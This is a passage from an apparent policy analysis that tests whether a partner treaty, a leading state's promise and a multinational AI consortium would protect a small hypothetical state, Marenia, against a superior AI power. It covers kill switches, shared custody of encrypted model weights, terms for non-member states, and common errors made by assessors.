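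The cyber defense center also keeps its model, so a cut-off no longer threatens it. It still fails, because the superior power's intelligence agencies can break into Marenian networks using their own computers. Marenia cannot trigger a response by itself, and the superior power can block a vote to punish it. The six founding governments could shut down the data centers, but they would hardly halt much of the world's AI over an intrusion into one tax office. Since the weakest entry decides the verdict, the arrangement fails, although it comes much closer to passing than the other two.

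Two changes would help. The accused member could lose its vote on penalties, so that 32 of the other 48 points would be enough to impose one. The consortium could also withhold part of an offender's dividends, a penalty small enough for members to use. If the project earned $100 billion a year, withholding a twentieth of the superior power's share would cost it $2.6 billion. With both changes, the arrangement would pass if members could detect most intrusions, which is the hardest part.

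### A new government in the leading state

All three arrangements would have to survive changes of government. If each election had a 10 percent chance of bringing a hostile government to power, the chance of this happening at least once over five elections would be 41 percent. Anyone designing an arrangement to last twenty years should plan for that possibility.

The new government could end the generous leader's promise on its first day, and it could end the treaty's protection that day too by using the security exception. The consortium would last longer because other governments hold some of the controls. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer a project with several governments, since the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

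The new government might still try to seize the project, and under Forethought's plan half of the data centers would be on that government's territory. Every founder would have access to kill switches and would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Unlocking the stored weights would require two-thirds of the founders, so a hostile leading state would need five accomplices. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and engineers in the host country might copy it then unless the hardware prevented them.

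If the kill switch works only when the data centers receive a signal, the host could disable it by unplugging the cable before seizing them. Bostrom suggests instead that the data centers run only while enough countries send them signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by withholding theirs, but no single country could. Unplugging the cable would also stop the machines. The host would have to rebuild the hardware to get around the system, which would take time and might alert the others.

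However, a kill switch can only turn things off. If Marenia's hospitals ran on the same data centers, using the switch to protect the hospitals would shut them down. Members need local copies before they can credibly threaten to use the switch.

### States outside the consortium

If Marenia stayed out, the consortium would itself be a superior AI power relative to it. *AGI and World Government* points out that a consortium could be harder to restrain than one country, because it might control the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer strong states outside. Forethought therefore recommends giving outsiders major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

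Forethought's detailed plan gives non-member countries in good standing cheap but restricted access to models and a share of the profits. Members also promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of these countries. If all 195 or so countries qualified, Marenia would hold about 0.03 percent of the equity, which would bring in roughly $320 million a year if the project earned $1 trillion.

These benefits would also give the consortium more to take away. A country that lost its good standing would lose its income and all AI-related trade, which might by then include most trade. It could lose its standing by training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, a test clear enough for inspectors to apply. But it could also lose its standing through "other aggressive action" against members, a phrase that a hostile majority might apply to Marenia's tax on AI companies.

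The members would decide who was in good standing. The nine founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to expel Marenia on their own. If Marenia then asked for its standing back, the leading state could block the request alone. Because so much depends on what happens when there is no majority, a country should keep its standing until an independent panel finds that it has broken a published rule.

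Marenia would be somewhat safer outside this consortium than facing its leader alone, because one government could not expel it just by changing its mind. But it would have no protection if the members turned hostile together, for instance because they all wanted to stop small states from taxing the project. To pass, the arrangement would have to give outsiders enforceable limits on the consortium and copies of essential models that its members could not reach. It should also give outsiders a right to join on published terms, whereas Forethought's draft lets members reject a willing applicant.

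### Which conditions can replace others

Where one state merely supplies another, affordable exit can replace secure access. If Marenia has a tested fallback that can take over in its hospitals within ten days, it hardly needs a guarantee from its supplier. A working copy on its own hardware can likewise replace an affordable route to another supplier, but only until the copy becomes outdated. A state with neither a copy nor such a route needs a forum that acts very quickly and someone who can make the supplier obey.

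Marenia's own records of outages can replace some of the superior power's disclosure, but Marenia would still need inspectors to catch subtle tampering with a model. Disclosure cannot replace any of the other conditions.

Nothing can replace enforceable limits on cyberattacks and military force, because the superior power must have a reason not to attack. Marenia could stop using every foreign supplier, and the superior power's agencies could still attack it. Better defenses would help, but not enough. If each of Marenia's three hundred public bodies had an independent 2 percent chance of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 99.8 percent. Cutting each body's risk to 0.2 percent would still leave a 45 percent chance.

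Improving one condition can also weaken another. Forethought wants its project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow development at dangerous moments. Members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere. This could make everyone safer, but open-weight models would probably fall further behind and become poorer fallbacks. A consortium that removes its members' alternatives has to give them stronger guarantees of access in return.

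### Whether a pass ends the superiority

The consortium might seem to do better only because it narrows the leading state's lead. Leicht says in *The Moonshot* that countries seeking a sovereign strategy have to compete at the frontier, and calls anything else "sovereignty theatre". One way to test whether the narrower lead explains the consortium's better result is to vary the size of the lead while keeping the arrangement the same.

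For Marenia's hospitals, control over the copy of the model they use matters far more than the size of the superior power's lead over other developers. If the lead shrinks from six months to one but Marenia has only the partner treaty, officials can still switch off the hospitals' model, and replacing it still takes fourteen months, so Marenia fails as before. If Marenia is in the consortium, the hospitals' model keeps running on Marenian chips even when the superior power secretly builds a model a year ahead of everyone else's.

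The suspicion is closer to the truth in cyber defense. A model a year ahead of Marenia's copy could find flaws that the copy misses and hide intrusions better, so the other members would struggle to prove that anyone had broken the limits. To keep those limits enforceable, the consortium might have to give every member its best defensive model before any member's agencies could use it. That would reduce the leading state's superiority in this one capability, but it could still have the most chips, the richest companies and the strongest army.

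Reducing the leader's superiority wouldn't necessarily make everyone free, either. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the US has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. It argues that mid-sized economies could build competitive frontier models by pooling their resources. AMC Insights (2026) notes that such a partnership would guarantee its members access to its models and influence over how they were trained, though computing power and energy have been hard to pool. If Marenia merely rented a model from the partnership, the partnership would be a third power that might dominate it.

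### Common errors

Assessors often mistake good conduct for constraint. Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, and the board of the International Monetary Fund rarely takes a formal vote. This could mean that members respect one another's interests, or that the weaker ones don't call votes they expect to lose. A better sign of constraint is a case where the leading state wanted something, lost and complied. If there has never been such a case, the assessor has to judge by what the rules would let a hostile government do.

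Another error is to count consent that a state gave because it had no alternative. Before Intelsat, European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but they realized their technology was not good enough and negotiated the best terms they could get. Something similar may be happening with Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* observes that Japan and South Korea joined despite rapidly growing suspicions about American trustworthiness, and that such countries tend to align with Washington when they have not built a framework of their own. An assessor should ask what a state would have lost by refusing at the time it signed. The agreement may still be valuable, as the Europeans' right to renegotiate was, but its value depends on its terms.

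Assessors also treat several weak conditions as if they added up to a strong one. Suppose an arrangement has a court, an inspector and a notice period, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping a hostile cut-off. If they worked independently, at least one would succeed 87.5 percent of the time. But if all three depend on the same minister's cooperation, they will fail together, and the chance is still only 50 percent. Rost predicts the same kind of failure in the oversight of superintelligent systems. An assessor can check for this by listing whose refusal would disable each safeguard. If the same name is listed for all of them, Marenia in effect has only one safeguard.
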